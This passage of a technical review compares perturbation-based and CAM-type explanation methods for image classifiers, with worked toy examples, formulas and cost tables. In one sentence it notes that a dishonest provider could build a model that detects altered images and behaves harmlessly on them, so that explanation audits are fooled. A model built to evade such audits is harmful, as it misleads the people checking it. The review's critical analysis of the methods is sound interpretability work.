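The "L" in LIME stands for "local", because the formula is meant to describe the model's behaviour near the original image. But coin tosses rarely produce a copy close to the original. With 60 superpixels, about 95 per cent of copies have between 23 and 37 hidden, so the fit depends mostly on images with about half their superpixels hidden.

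The formula may also fit the model badly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that a LIME explanation is meaningful only if the formula approximates the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They also pointed out that no choice of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the evidence is the tone of the whole image and hiding patches won't reveal it.

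### Shapley values: adding regions in every order

In game theory, the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average amount that they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models under the name SHAP. For an image, the regions are the players and the model's output is the winnings:

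φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) - v(S)]

The sum is over all sets S of regions that don't include region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i, and the second is what i adds when it comes right after them.

The Shapley values of all regions add up to v(D) minus the output for a completely hidden image. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to split the output into a sum of scores that has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a region's score can't fall if the model changes so that the region adds at least as much as before in every combination.

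An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of regions, which is 8 outputs for three regions but more than 10^15 for 50. In practice, users estimate the values by sampling. They start with the whole image hidden, uncover the regions one at a time in a random order, note each change in the output, and average each region's changes over many orders. With 50 regions and 100 orders, this takes about 4,900 model calls.

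Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values with LIME's regression but replaces LIME's default weights, which don't produce Shapley values. A copy with k of the d regions visible has the weight (d - 1) / (C(d,k) · k · (d - k)), where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d. Kernel SHAP needs fewer model calls than sampling orders of the regions does for similar accuracy.

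### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE doesn't compare outputs with and without a region. It gives each pixel the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues estimate this average from N masks:

R(p) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ_i v(M_i) · M_i(p)

Here v(M_i) is the output for the image under mask i, M_i(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, and E[M] is the expected mask value, which is 0.5 in their experiments.

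RISE makes each mask by filling a 7-by-7 grid with random zeros and ones. It enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blurs the edges between cells, and shifts it by a random distance of up to one cell. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the hidden parts. Masking every pixel independently would create far more possible masks to sample from, and the scattered changes might act like an adversarial attack.

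Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. For one photograph of a group of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow", and the heatmap for that label highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

### One model and four sets of scores

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. A model outputs 0.9 if at least one of A and B is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. C has no effect on the output.

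| Method | A | B | C | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop in output when only this region disappears |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Average gain from adding the region, over all orders |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Average output with the region minus average output without it |
| RISE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Average output when the region is visible |

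**Occlusion.** Suppose regions A and B of an image carry the same information. If the user hides only one of them, the other stays visible and the output remains at 0.9, so each region gets a score of zero. The heatmap is blank, although hiding both regions would lower the output to 0.1. Covert and colleagues warn of this effect for any group of features that carry the same information.

The three regions can appear in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and raises the output by 0.8 each time. In the other three, B has already raised the output and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, 0.4.

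**LIME.** Of the eight combinations of visible and hidden regions, the four with A visible always give an output of 0.9, and the four with A hidden average 0.5. Covert and colleagues show that a fit that weights all combinations equally and has no penalty gives A a coefficient equal to this difference, 0.4, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The fitted formula is 0.3 + 0.4 z_A + 0.4 z_B. For the unaltered image, it predicts 1.1, which is impossible for a probability.

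RISE gives A a score of 0.9 because the output is always 0.9 when A is visible. When C is visible, A or B is also visible three quarters of the time, so C's score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The average over all masks is also 0.7, so C's score doesn't mean that C matters. If the user rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, C drops to 0, and A and B rise to 1.

Occlusion's zeros are correct, though they may make it look like the worst of the four here, because the model needs only one of the two regions and can do without either A or B. If the model instead output 0.9 only when both were visible, occlusion would give each region 0.8, while Shapley values and the evenly weighted LIME fit would still give each 0.4. A user who sees only the 0.4s can't tell whether either region is enough or both are necessary.

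Shapley values and LIME also don't always agree the way they do in this example. If C were also enough on its own, each region's Shapley value would be about 0.27, while the LIME fit would give each region 0.2.

LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the copies. In the original example, the default weights would give A and B about 0.18 each, less than half their scores under equal weights, because the default weights favour copies with few hidden regions, and in those copies B is usually visible when A is hidden. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that the choice of weights strongly affects how a model's non-linear effects are divided among features.

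All four methods had the same access to the same model but measured different things. They are all "model-agnostic" under the access definition, but a user can't tell from that label how to read the numbers.

### What LIME's scores mean for very simple models

Garreau and Mardaoui studied LIME on models simple enough that anyone can work out what the explanation should be. They first proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of altered copies grows. The number of copies the proof requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), a factor of about 6 × 10^27 at the default setting. The proof therefore doesn't cover the usual 1,000 copies, though far fewer than it requires may be enough in practice.

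They also derived a formula for the values on which the coefficients settle. When all copies have nearly equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel j is:

β_j = 2 · (average output with j visible - average output over all copies)

The first average is the value RISE would assign to superpixel j if it used the same copies. In the three-region example, A gets 2 × (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.4 and C gets 2 × (0.7 - 0.7) = 0.

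A simple shape detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If LIME fills hidden superpixels with black and the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape instead extends over p superpixels and the perturbed copies of the image have nearly equal weight, each of the p superpixels gets about 1/2^(p-1).

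Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, because only the relevant superpixels get any credit and they share it equally. But the total shrinks as p grows. Two superpixels get 1/2 each, for a total of 1, while five get 1/16 each, for a total of 5/16. So the same shape looks less important if the segmentation is finer. If the shape extends even a few pixels into another superpixel, p rises by one and each superpixel's score halves.

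**Linear models.** For a model that multiplies each pixel value x_u by a weight λ_u and adds up the results, the coefficient of superpixel j is:

β_j = Σ_u λ_u · (x_u - fill_u)

The sum runs over the pixels in the superpixel. In one test with a black fill, a superpixel received a score of zero even though the model's weights for its pixels were large, because those pixels were already black.

The formula also implies that LIME's default fill can give a score of zero to a region the model relies on. Suppose a model responds to the overall brightness of a superpixel and gives each of its pixels the same weight. The default fill is the superpixel's average colour, so the differences between the pixels and the fill add up to zero, and the superpixel's score is zero. The default is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a network responds to the brightness of a lung in an X-ray.

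Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from a fill image to the real one. They added up its values within each superpixel, listed the top five superpixels from each method, and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 to 0.43 for three large ImageNet networks, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

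A method that uses gradients can thus measure nearly the same thing as one that uses only outputs, at least on smooth, simple models. The gradient method also took less computation, with 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 model calls.

### Superpixels, mask sizes and random samples

The finished heatmap rarely shows how the software divided the image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly change the superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. Superpixels also work poorly when one object partly covers another. *LIMEcraft* lets users outline regions themselves, such as a skin lesion. These regions are more meaningful, but the user's expectations may influence the explanation.

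Scanned documents pose a similar problem, since black text on white paper gives an algorithm little colour to group pixels by. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways of dividing up such images for LIME.

RISE's 7-by-7 grid limits detail much as superpixels do. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so RISE cannot isolate details much smaller than that. Petsiuk and colleagues found that the maps were sometimes noisy, especially when objects in the image differed in size. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting the number, size and stride of the masks.

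Some of the noise arises because RISE divides by the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible instead of the actual number. If 55 of 100 masks leave a region visible when 50 were expected, its score will be about 10 per cent too high, even if the region is irrelevant. With 4,000 masks, the typical error from this source is under 2 per cent.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. It computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, using the same superpixels but different random copies each time. Standard LIME's rankings of the top ten superpixels had an average agreement of 0.889 across the ten runs, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

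The agreement is good, but the experiment kept the superpixels and the type of fill fixed, so it measured only the effect of random sampling. A LIME explanation can be the same on every run and still depend heavily on choices like these, which the user never sees.

### Fill values and unnatural images

A network can't process an image with a hole in it, so every perturbation method has to replace the pixels it removes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested at least eleven fill values, including black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise and shuffled pixels.

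A fill can reveal a region's importance only if it changes the region. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that an important region may get a low score because it already resembles the fill. Calm water usually looks dark in radar images, so a black fill could leave a flooded field almost unchanged. *Hide and Seek* (2026) similarly uses both a white fill and a dark one, because with only one, either light or dark objects would always contrast more strongly with the fill.

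The altered images also look unlike anything in the training data. If the output drops when a grey square covers a dog's face, the cause may be the missing face or the square itself. Filling the covered area can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as "balloon".

Blurring avoids sharp edges but may remove too little information. According to Covert and colleagues, it fails to hide large, smooth objects such as mountains. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings.

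The best fill also depends on the data. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used maps of silicon wafers in which zero means background, so filling with zeros is a natural way to remove a defect. Switching to a blur changed the ranking of different models' heatmaps in a faithfulness test.

Another solution is to fill the hidden region with plausible content from a generative model. Covert and colleagues justify this theoretically, arguing that removing a region properly means averaging the model's output over everything that could realistically appear there, given the rest of the image. SHAP is defined using the same average, but Kernel SHAP usually fills hidden parts with values from other examples, which treats the parts of an image as independent.

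*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, a version of LIME that replaces the grey fill with generated content. But realistic fills can make the results less stable. In the experiment from *Inpainting Insights*, agreement between runs was 0.889 for standard LIME, 0.723 for LIME-G and 0.852 for LILI, another variant with generated fills.

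Generated fills also change what the score means. If a dog's head is masked but its body is visible, a good generative model will probably paint a new head. The output may then hardly change, even if the network relied on the original head. This result is reasonable as a measure of what the head adds to the rest of the picture, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which parts of the image the network used.

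### The number of model calls

| Method | Example setting | Model calls per heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | 1 forward pass and 1 partial backward pass |
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, moved 8 pixels at a time | 442, including the unaltered image |
| LIME | Default number of copies | 1,000 |
| Shapley values | 50 regions, 100 random orders | About 4,900 |
| RISE | VGG-16 or ResNet-50 | 4,000 or 8,000 |

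The time this takes depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. On a laptop, they could explain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, in under three seconds, even with 5,000 altered copies. Hardware is much faster now, and computers can process many altered images at once. But some users still pay a vendor for each query, and a hospital may need explanations for very large images, such as whole tissue slides, for which Innani and colleagues suggest coarser versions of RISE.

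Newer methods search for the most important regions instead of sampling at random. A greedy search starts with everything hidden and repeatedly uncovers the region that raises the output most. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 calls. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that a greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. In the version of the three-region example where the model needs both A and B, uncovering any single region gives 0.1, so the first step has no basis for choosing A or B over C.

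Their own method, TRACE, tests sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest outputs and samples more sets like them. Gu and colleagues used it on a convolutional network, on image classifiers of other types, and on two language models that answer questions about pictures. When the language models reported objects that weren't in the picture, applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94 per cent of the errors for one model and 96 per cent for the other. TRACE is model-agnostic under both definitions because it needs only outputs and runs on very different kinds of model.

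### What identical outputs guarantee

All four methods calculate their scores from outputs alone. Two models that give the same output for every image therefore get the same heatmap, apart from sampling noise, which is also identical if the random masks are the same. Grad-CAM may give such models different heatmaps, because two networks can produce identical outputs from different feature maps.

The condition covers altered images as well as ordinary ones. If two models agree on every natural photograph but respond differently to grey patches, their heatmaps can differ. A dishonest provider could exploit this by building a model that recognises altered images and behaves harmlessly on them. Garreau and Mardaoui mention attacks on LIME as one of its known weaknesses.

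These methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with any model design but can't reveal that design. In the three-region example, one model might check for A first and check for B only if A is missing, while another might always check for both. Their outputs agree for all eight combinations, so no amount of sampling with these regions and this fill can distinguish them.

For Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, occlusion highlighted the wheel, and only the feature maps inside the network showed that it also responded strongly to the text.

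## Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the dispute over Grad-CAM's label

Grad-CAM uses a network's feature maps and gradients, so it doesn't work on a system that returns only predictions. Some researchers nevertheless call it model-agnostic, while others call it model-specific. They agree on how it works but use the labels differently.

### Researchers who use each label

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with where 25 people looked while sorting photographs of lighthouses, offices, deserts and other scenes. They call Grad-CAM "a model-agnostic method" because it is "applicable to a wide range of CNN architectures". This is the coverage definition, restricted to convolutional networks. They also say that vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, still lacked support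 for explanation methods, so they evidently didn't expect Grad-CAM to cover every image classifier.

Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a version of CAM for any network built on convolutional layers. They applied it to networks with fully connected layers, to a 200-layer ResNet and to convolutional networks joined to recurrent ones, which process text word by word. Grad-CAM therefore works on many more networks than CAM. Innani and colleagues call it "architecture-agnostic" because, unlike CAM, it doesn't need global average pooling. But under their own definition of "model-specific", which is based on access, Grad-CAM is still model-specific.

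*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which covers 31 studies of clinical systems, uses both labels for Grad-CAM. Its taxonomy lists the method as model-specific, but its abstract reports that over 80 per cent of the studies used "post-hoc, model-agnostic approaches such as SHAP and Grad-CAM". A hospital with a closed commercial system couldn't use Grad-CAM, so this figure doesn't give the share of studies whose tools the hospital could use.

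In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) merged a Grad-CAM heatmap with one from Score-CAM, a method described below. They tested the "model-agnostic properties" of the combined method on general-purpose image datasets, but changing the dataset doesn't show whether a method works on other models. Their "architecture-agnostic evaluation" used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, which are all convolutional networks.

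### Sokol and Flach's three degrees

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose that developers publish a checklist of properties with every explanation method. One is portability, which they divide into three degrees. Model-agnostic methods work with any family of models. Model class-specific methods suit one family, such as linear models or models made of logical rules. Model-specific methods apply only to a particular model, and Sokol and Flach give decision trees as an example.

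Grad-CAM's category depends on what counts as a family of models. If convolutional networks are a family, Grad-CAM is model class-specific. This fits both what Müller and colleagues wrote about its coverage and the clinical survey's taxonomy, which defines model-specific methods as "limited to certain families of model architectures". If the family is all neural networks, convolutional networks are only one kind of member, and Grad-CAM is model-specific.

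The three degrees also don't cover how much access to the model a method needs. A method could work only on convolutional networks and still need only their outputs. The checklist has a separate item for caveats and assumptions, where a developer could state that Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) sorts explanation methods by what they need from the model. Gradient-based methods need only a model whose gradients can be computed, internal methods also use parts of the architecture, and black-box methods assume nothing about the model. Grad-CAM uses gradients, but the paper classifies it as internal because it also needs feature maps.

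### A formal definition by access

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, define the labels mathematically. They use category theory, which describes processes by what goes in, what comes out and how one process feeds into another. Write X for a model's inputs, Y for its outputs and P for its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The definitions then differ only in what the explainer receives:

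- A model-agnostic explainer receives Y × X, the outputs together with the inputs.
- A model-specific explainer receives Y × X × P, which adds the parameters.

Grad-CAM is model-specific under this definition because computing its feature maps and gradients requires the model's parameters. The formula concerns this access to the model, but Barbiero and colleagues also give a reason based on which models a method can explain. They put heatmap methods like Grad-CAM in this group because they "can only explain gradient-based systems".

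The notation also doesn't distinguish running a model from reading its parameters. Barbiero and colleagues give RISE and occlusion as examples of "forward-based" explainers, whose formula includes P. Both methods run the model on altered images, which uses its parameters, but the person making the heatmap sees only the outputs.

Their category for Grad-CAM, "backward-based", doesn't fit exactly either. The category's formula uses the gradient of the training error with respect to the parameters, whereas Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score with respect to feature maps.

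### One method in different categories

Speith found similar problems in the eleven papers mentioned earlier, which date from 2019 to 2021. Some of them sort methods by how they work and some by what they produce. Others use dimensions such as post-hoc and model-agnostic, or mix several of these approaches.

Speith's table compares how five taxonomies classify seven well-known methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT but not Grad-CAM. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal values for an image with its values for a reference image, then passes the differences back through the layers. One taxonomy puts Integrated Gradients under gradients and DeepLIFT under perturbation. Another puts Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure.

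Both versions are defensible. Integrated Gradients computes gradients on altered copies of the image, and DeepLIFT involves both a changed input and the network's layers. Many methods belong to more than one such category, though taxonomies often present the categories as mutually exclusive.

Two of the eleven papers also have taxonomies in which visual explanations and explanations of single predictions can't be model-specific. A Grad-CAM heatmap is both, so these taxonomies have no model-specific category for it. Speith sees no basis for the exclusion and proposes a taxonomy with separate dimensions, most of which allow several answers. But the dimension for the range of models a method works on still has only two options, "model-agnostic" and "model-specific", so the proposal doesn't settle how to label Grad-CAM.

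### Score-CAM: no gradients, but feature maps

Reviews often divide CAM-type methods into gradient-based and gradient-free ones. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), which covers 57 papers, describes the first group as fast but coarse and the second as possibly more faithful but more computationally demanding. The gradient-free methods are not model-agnostic, because they still need the network's feature maps.

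The best-known example comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*. They doubted that gradients measure a feature map's importance well. To check, they took three feature maps, kept only the part of a picture that each one highlighted, and recorded how much the score for the target class rose. The map with the largest Grad-CAM weight covered the head, yet it raised the score least. Score-CAM replaces the gradients with this kind of measurement:

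1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A_k at the target layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each rescaled map, which darkens the places where the map is low.
4. Run the network on each masked image. Subtract the class score for a fill image, such as a black one, and call the result s_k.
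5. Turn the results into channel weights that add up to one: α_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m).
6. Add up the feature maps using these weights and set negative values to zero, as in Grad-CAM.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble RISE, with feature maps used instead of random masks. But both the masks and the maps in the final sum come from inside the network.

Step 5 can give a positive heatmap value to a region that lowers the score, as the four-cell example from earlier shows. In that network, a snout at the top left raises the score for "dog" and striped fur at the bottom right lowers it. Suppose each quarter of the photograph affects only the matching cell, and a black image gives zeros everywhere. The mask from the snout map leaves only the snout visible, which gives a score of 0.5. The mask from the stripe map leaves only the stripes, which gives -0.125. Step 5 turns these scores into weights of about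 0.65 and 0.35, so the heatmap has 2.6 at the top left and 0.7 at the bottom right.

Score-CAM therefore colours the stripes as weak support for "dog", although they count against it. Grad-CAM left that cell blank. The exponential function in step 5 never gives a negative weight, so Score-CAM can also show evidence against a class as support for it in a full-sized network.

The steps above follow the published pseudocode, which uses raw class scores in step 4, but Wang and colleagues recommend values after softmax. When they used raw scores on a picture of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "tiger cat" also covered the dog. Using values after softmax clearly separated the two classes. Someone who reports only that they used Score-CAM has therefore left out a choice that can change the heatmap.

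Wang and colleagues compared methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used each method's heatmap to choose half the pixels in each photograph to hide, then measured VGG-16's output for the target class.

| Method | Average drop in output | Images where the output rose |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| RISE | 47.0% | 14.0% |

Score-CAM did best by a wide margin, but the test probably favours it. The test masks the image and measures the output, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights.

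The method needs one forward pass for each feature map, so it needs 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for the ResNet-152 that Müller and colleagues used. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), gradient-free CAM-type methods typically take hundreds of times as long as gradient-based ones.

### Ablation-CAM: switching off feature maps

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) also avoids gradients. It sets one feature map to zero at a time, runs the rest of the network and records how far the class score falls. The channel's weight is this fall divided by the original score.

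In the four-cell example, switching off the snout map lowers the score by 0.5, from 0.375 to -0.125, and switching off the stripe map raises it by 0.125. Ablation-CAM's weights for the two maps therefore have a ratio of 4 to -1, compared with 2 to -1 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's weights measure how much the score changes when a map changes slightly, while Ablation-CAM's also depend on how active the map was for this image.

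Ablation-CAM uses no gradients, but it arguably needs more access than Grad-CAM because the user has to overwrite feature-map values partway through the computation. A vendor might let customers read these values but not change them.

### Integrated Gradients: gradients, but no target layer

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method with the opposite needs. Integrated Gradients uses gradients but no feature maps. It starts from a fill image x', usually black, and gradually turns it into the real image x. At each stage it computes the gradient of the model's output F with respect to every pixel value. The score of pixel value i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

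IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + t(x - x'))/∂x_i dt

Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Averaging gradients along a path can capture an input's effect even when the ordinary gradient is zero. For example, a model with one input might have the output f(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient heatmap would show the input as irrelevant. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

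Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and the fill image. Shapley values have the same property, yet the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the fill values are both 0. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the fill values to the inputs. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

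The clinical survey lists Integrated Gradients among "architecture-specific saliency maps", next to CAM and Grad-CAM, although the method's formula contains no layer, filter or feature map. It applies to any differentiable model, convolutional or not. Unlike LIME, it isn't useful for a random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

A user could in principle estimate Integrated Gradients from outputs alone, by changing each pixel value slightly and recording the effect, because the gradient at the input depends only on how outputs change with inputs. This is rarely practical, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and 20 gradients would take about three million model calls. Grad-CAM's gradients can't be estimated this way, because a user who controls only the input can't adjust one value in a feature map and leave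 the others alone.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. An explanation method has implementation invariance if it gives identical results for any two such networks. Integrated Gradients has this property because equal functions have equal gradients.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that SHAP has it, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not have it. Both pass the output back through the network one layer at a time.

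Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure of DeepLIFT and LRP to their use of differences over large steps instead of gradients. Both methods do this to avoid the flat regions where gradients vanish. The chain rule combines the gradients of successive layers, and the result is the same however a function is divided into layers. The rule doesn't hold in general for differences over large steps, so the division into layers can affect the result.

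"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, argues for implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanations. Its first reason is that an explanation distributes credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't involve the layers in between. Its second is that training could reach either of two sets of parameters that compute the same function, perhaps only because of a different random start, and it would be odd for the explanation to change for that reason.

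This is convincing for someone who wants to know how a prediction depends on the image, but less so for a developer who needs a method for inspecting the network's internals to find a faulty filter.

### A network that mirrors its feature maps

The following constructed example shows that Grad-CAM lacks implementation invariance. Take a network with CAM's architecture, which averages each of its last feature maps and feeds the averages to one linear layer. Just before the averaging, insert a new layer that swaps left and right in every feature map. If a map has n columns, the new layer outputs:

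B_k(i,j) = A_k(i, n + 1 - j)

The average of a map doesn't depend on the order of its values, so the linear layer receives the same numbers as before, and every class score stays the same for every possible image. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley values therefore give the same heatmaps, apart from sampling noise, and so does Integrated Gradients.

Now apply Grad-CAM with the new layer as the target layer. The gradient of the score is still w_k/Z at every location, so the channel weights α_k don't change either. But Grad-CAM multiplies them by the mirrored maps:

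Σ_k α_k B_k(i,j) = Σ_k α_k A_k(i, n + 1 - j)

The new heatmap is the old one with left and right swapped. In the four-cell example, the snout is at the top left of the photograph, but Grad-CAM now colours the empty top right. The class score is still 0.375.

If the user chooses the layer before the mirror, the heatmap is correct. The network and its prediction are the same in both cases, but the two heatmaps highlight opposite sides of the photograph. Innani and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the target layer, and in this network a reader couldn't interpret the heatmap without knowing the layer.

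Grad-CAM's arithmetic is correct at both layers. In the network as built, the top right cell of the new layer contributes the most to the score. The error comes from enlarging the grid and laying it over the photograph, which assumes that each cell still corresponds to the part of the image it covers.

CAM and Ablation-CAM rely on the same assumption and produce the same kind of mirrored heatmap. Score-CAM relies on the assumption twice, because it also uses the enlarged feature maps as masks. In the example, its masks would now leave only empty quarters of the photograph visible. Both feature maps would get a weight of 0.5, so the cells would change in brightness as well as position. The assumption can also lead Score-CAM to highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output.

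### Do ordinary networks keep feature maps aligned?

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) gives the usual justification for Grad-CAM, that convolutional layers "retain some spatial information". A filter covers only a small neighbourhood and does the same thing at every position, so a few layers of small filters can't mirror a whole feature map.

Convolutional layers can shift a pattern across the grid. A 3-by-3 filter whose only non-zero weight is in the middle of its left column copies every value one cell to the right. VGG-16 has three convolutional layers that work on 14-by-14 grids, and three such filters in a row would move a pattern by three cells, or 48 pixels in the input image. Training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly penalise such a shift, but the shift usually wouldn't help the network answer correctly either. ResNets have some extra protection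 because each block adds its input to its output, which keeps an unshifted copy in place.

Even without a shift, positions in the heatmap correspond only loosely to positions in the image. A value in VGG-16's last convolutional layer can depend on an area 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The pixels near the centre of that area usually have the most influence, but the heatmap assigns the whole value to a block 16 pixels wide.

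The localisation results reported earlier suggest that locations in a feature map usually correspond roughly to the same locations in the image. But photographers often put the main object in the middle, where a mirrored heatmap would still highlight it.

A user who sees an odd heatmap can check whether the feature maps are aligned with the image. Müller and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, whereas people looked at the upper part. The network probably relied on the lower part, but feature maps that had shifted downwards would produce a similar heatmap. Hiding the top and the bottom of the tower in turn would help distinguish the two explanations, because occlusion doesn't use feature maps.

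Mathematical guarantees don't remove the need for such checks. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) recommends CAM for sensitive uses when the network has the architecture CAM requires, because the heatmap highlights only locations that the network used. Grad-CAM has the same guarantee on these networks, but not on networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The guarantee also applies to locations in the feature maps, so it holds for the mirrored network even though that network's heatmap points to the wrong side of the photograph.

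Alignment is harder to assume for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a patch can typically take in information from any other patch, however far away. To use Grad-CAM, researchers have to decide which of these numbers to treat as feature maps and how to arrange them in a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers, and only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that did. In the other 149, readers can't tell from the name "Grad-CAM" exactly how the heatmap was made.

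### Access, coverage and architecture compared

The last column of this table shows whether rebuilding the network can change a heatmap even if every output stays the same.

| Method | Access it needs | Models it runs on | Can rebuilding change the heatmap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, RISE | Outputs for altered images | Any image classifier | No, apart from sampling noise |
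| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the input | Differentiable models | No |
| DeepLIFT, LRP | Values and weights in every layer | Mainly neural networks | Yes |
| CAM | Last feature maps and final weights | Convolutional networks that end in averaging and one linear layer | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients at the target layer | Convolutional networks, and transformers after adaptation | Yes |
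| Score-CAM | Feature maps, and outputs for masked images | Convolutional networks | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM | Feature maps, and the ability to switch them off | Convolutional networks | Yes |

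## A network that cannot see part of the image

The mirrored network was a constructed example, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a real network that cannot use the bottom strip of any photograph. Changing that strip never changes the class scores, so nothing in it can explain them. Nobody knows for certain which parts of a photograph an ordinary network used, but here the researchers knew in advance that the network did not use the strip, which is about a quarter of the image.

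### Cutting off the lower rows

They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, so the last convolutional layer passes 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 values straight to the first dense (fully connected) layer. In that layer, they set every weight for the bottom nine rows of the maps to zero and kept those weights at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows can affect the class scores.

The unseen part of the photograph is smaller than nine fourteenths, because each feature-map value depends on more than the block of pixels it covers. The top five rows of cells cover the first 80 rows of pixels, but the 196-pixel-wide area that can influence each value extends 90 pixels beyond the value's block on each side. The fifth row of cells can therefore depend on pixels as far down as row 170. The last 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output.

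The masked network classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the mask. With five guesses, the figures were 87.0 and 90.4 per cent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because the main object is usually near the middle of the photograph.

### Two animals, one of them out of sight

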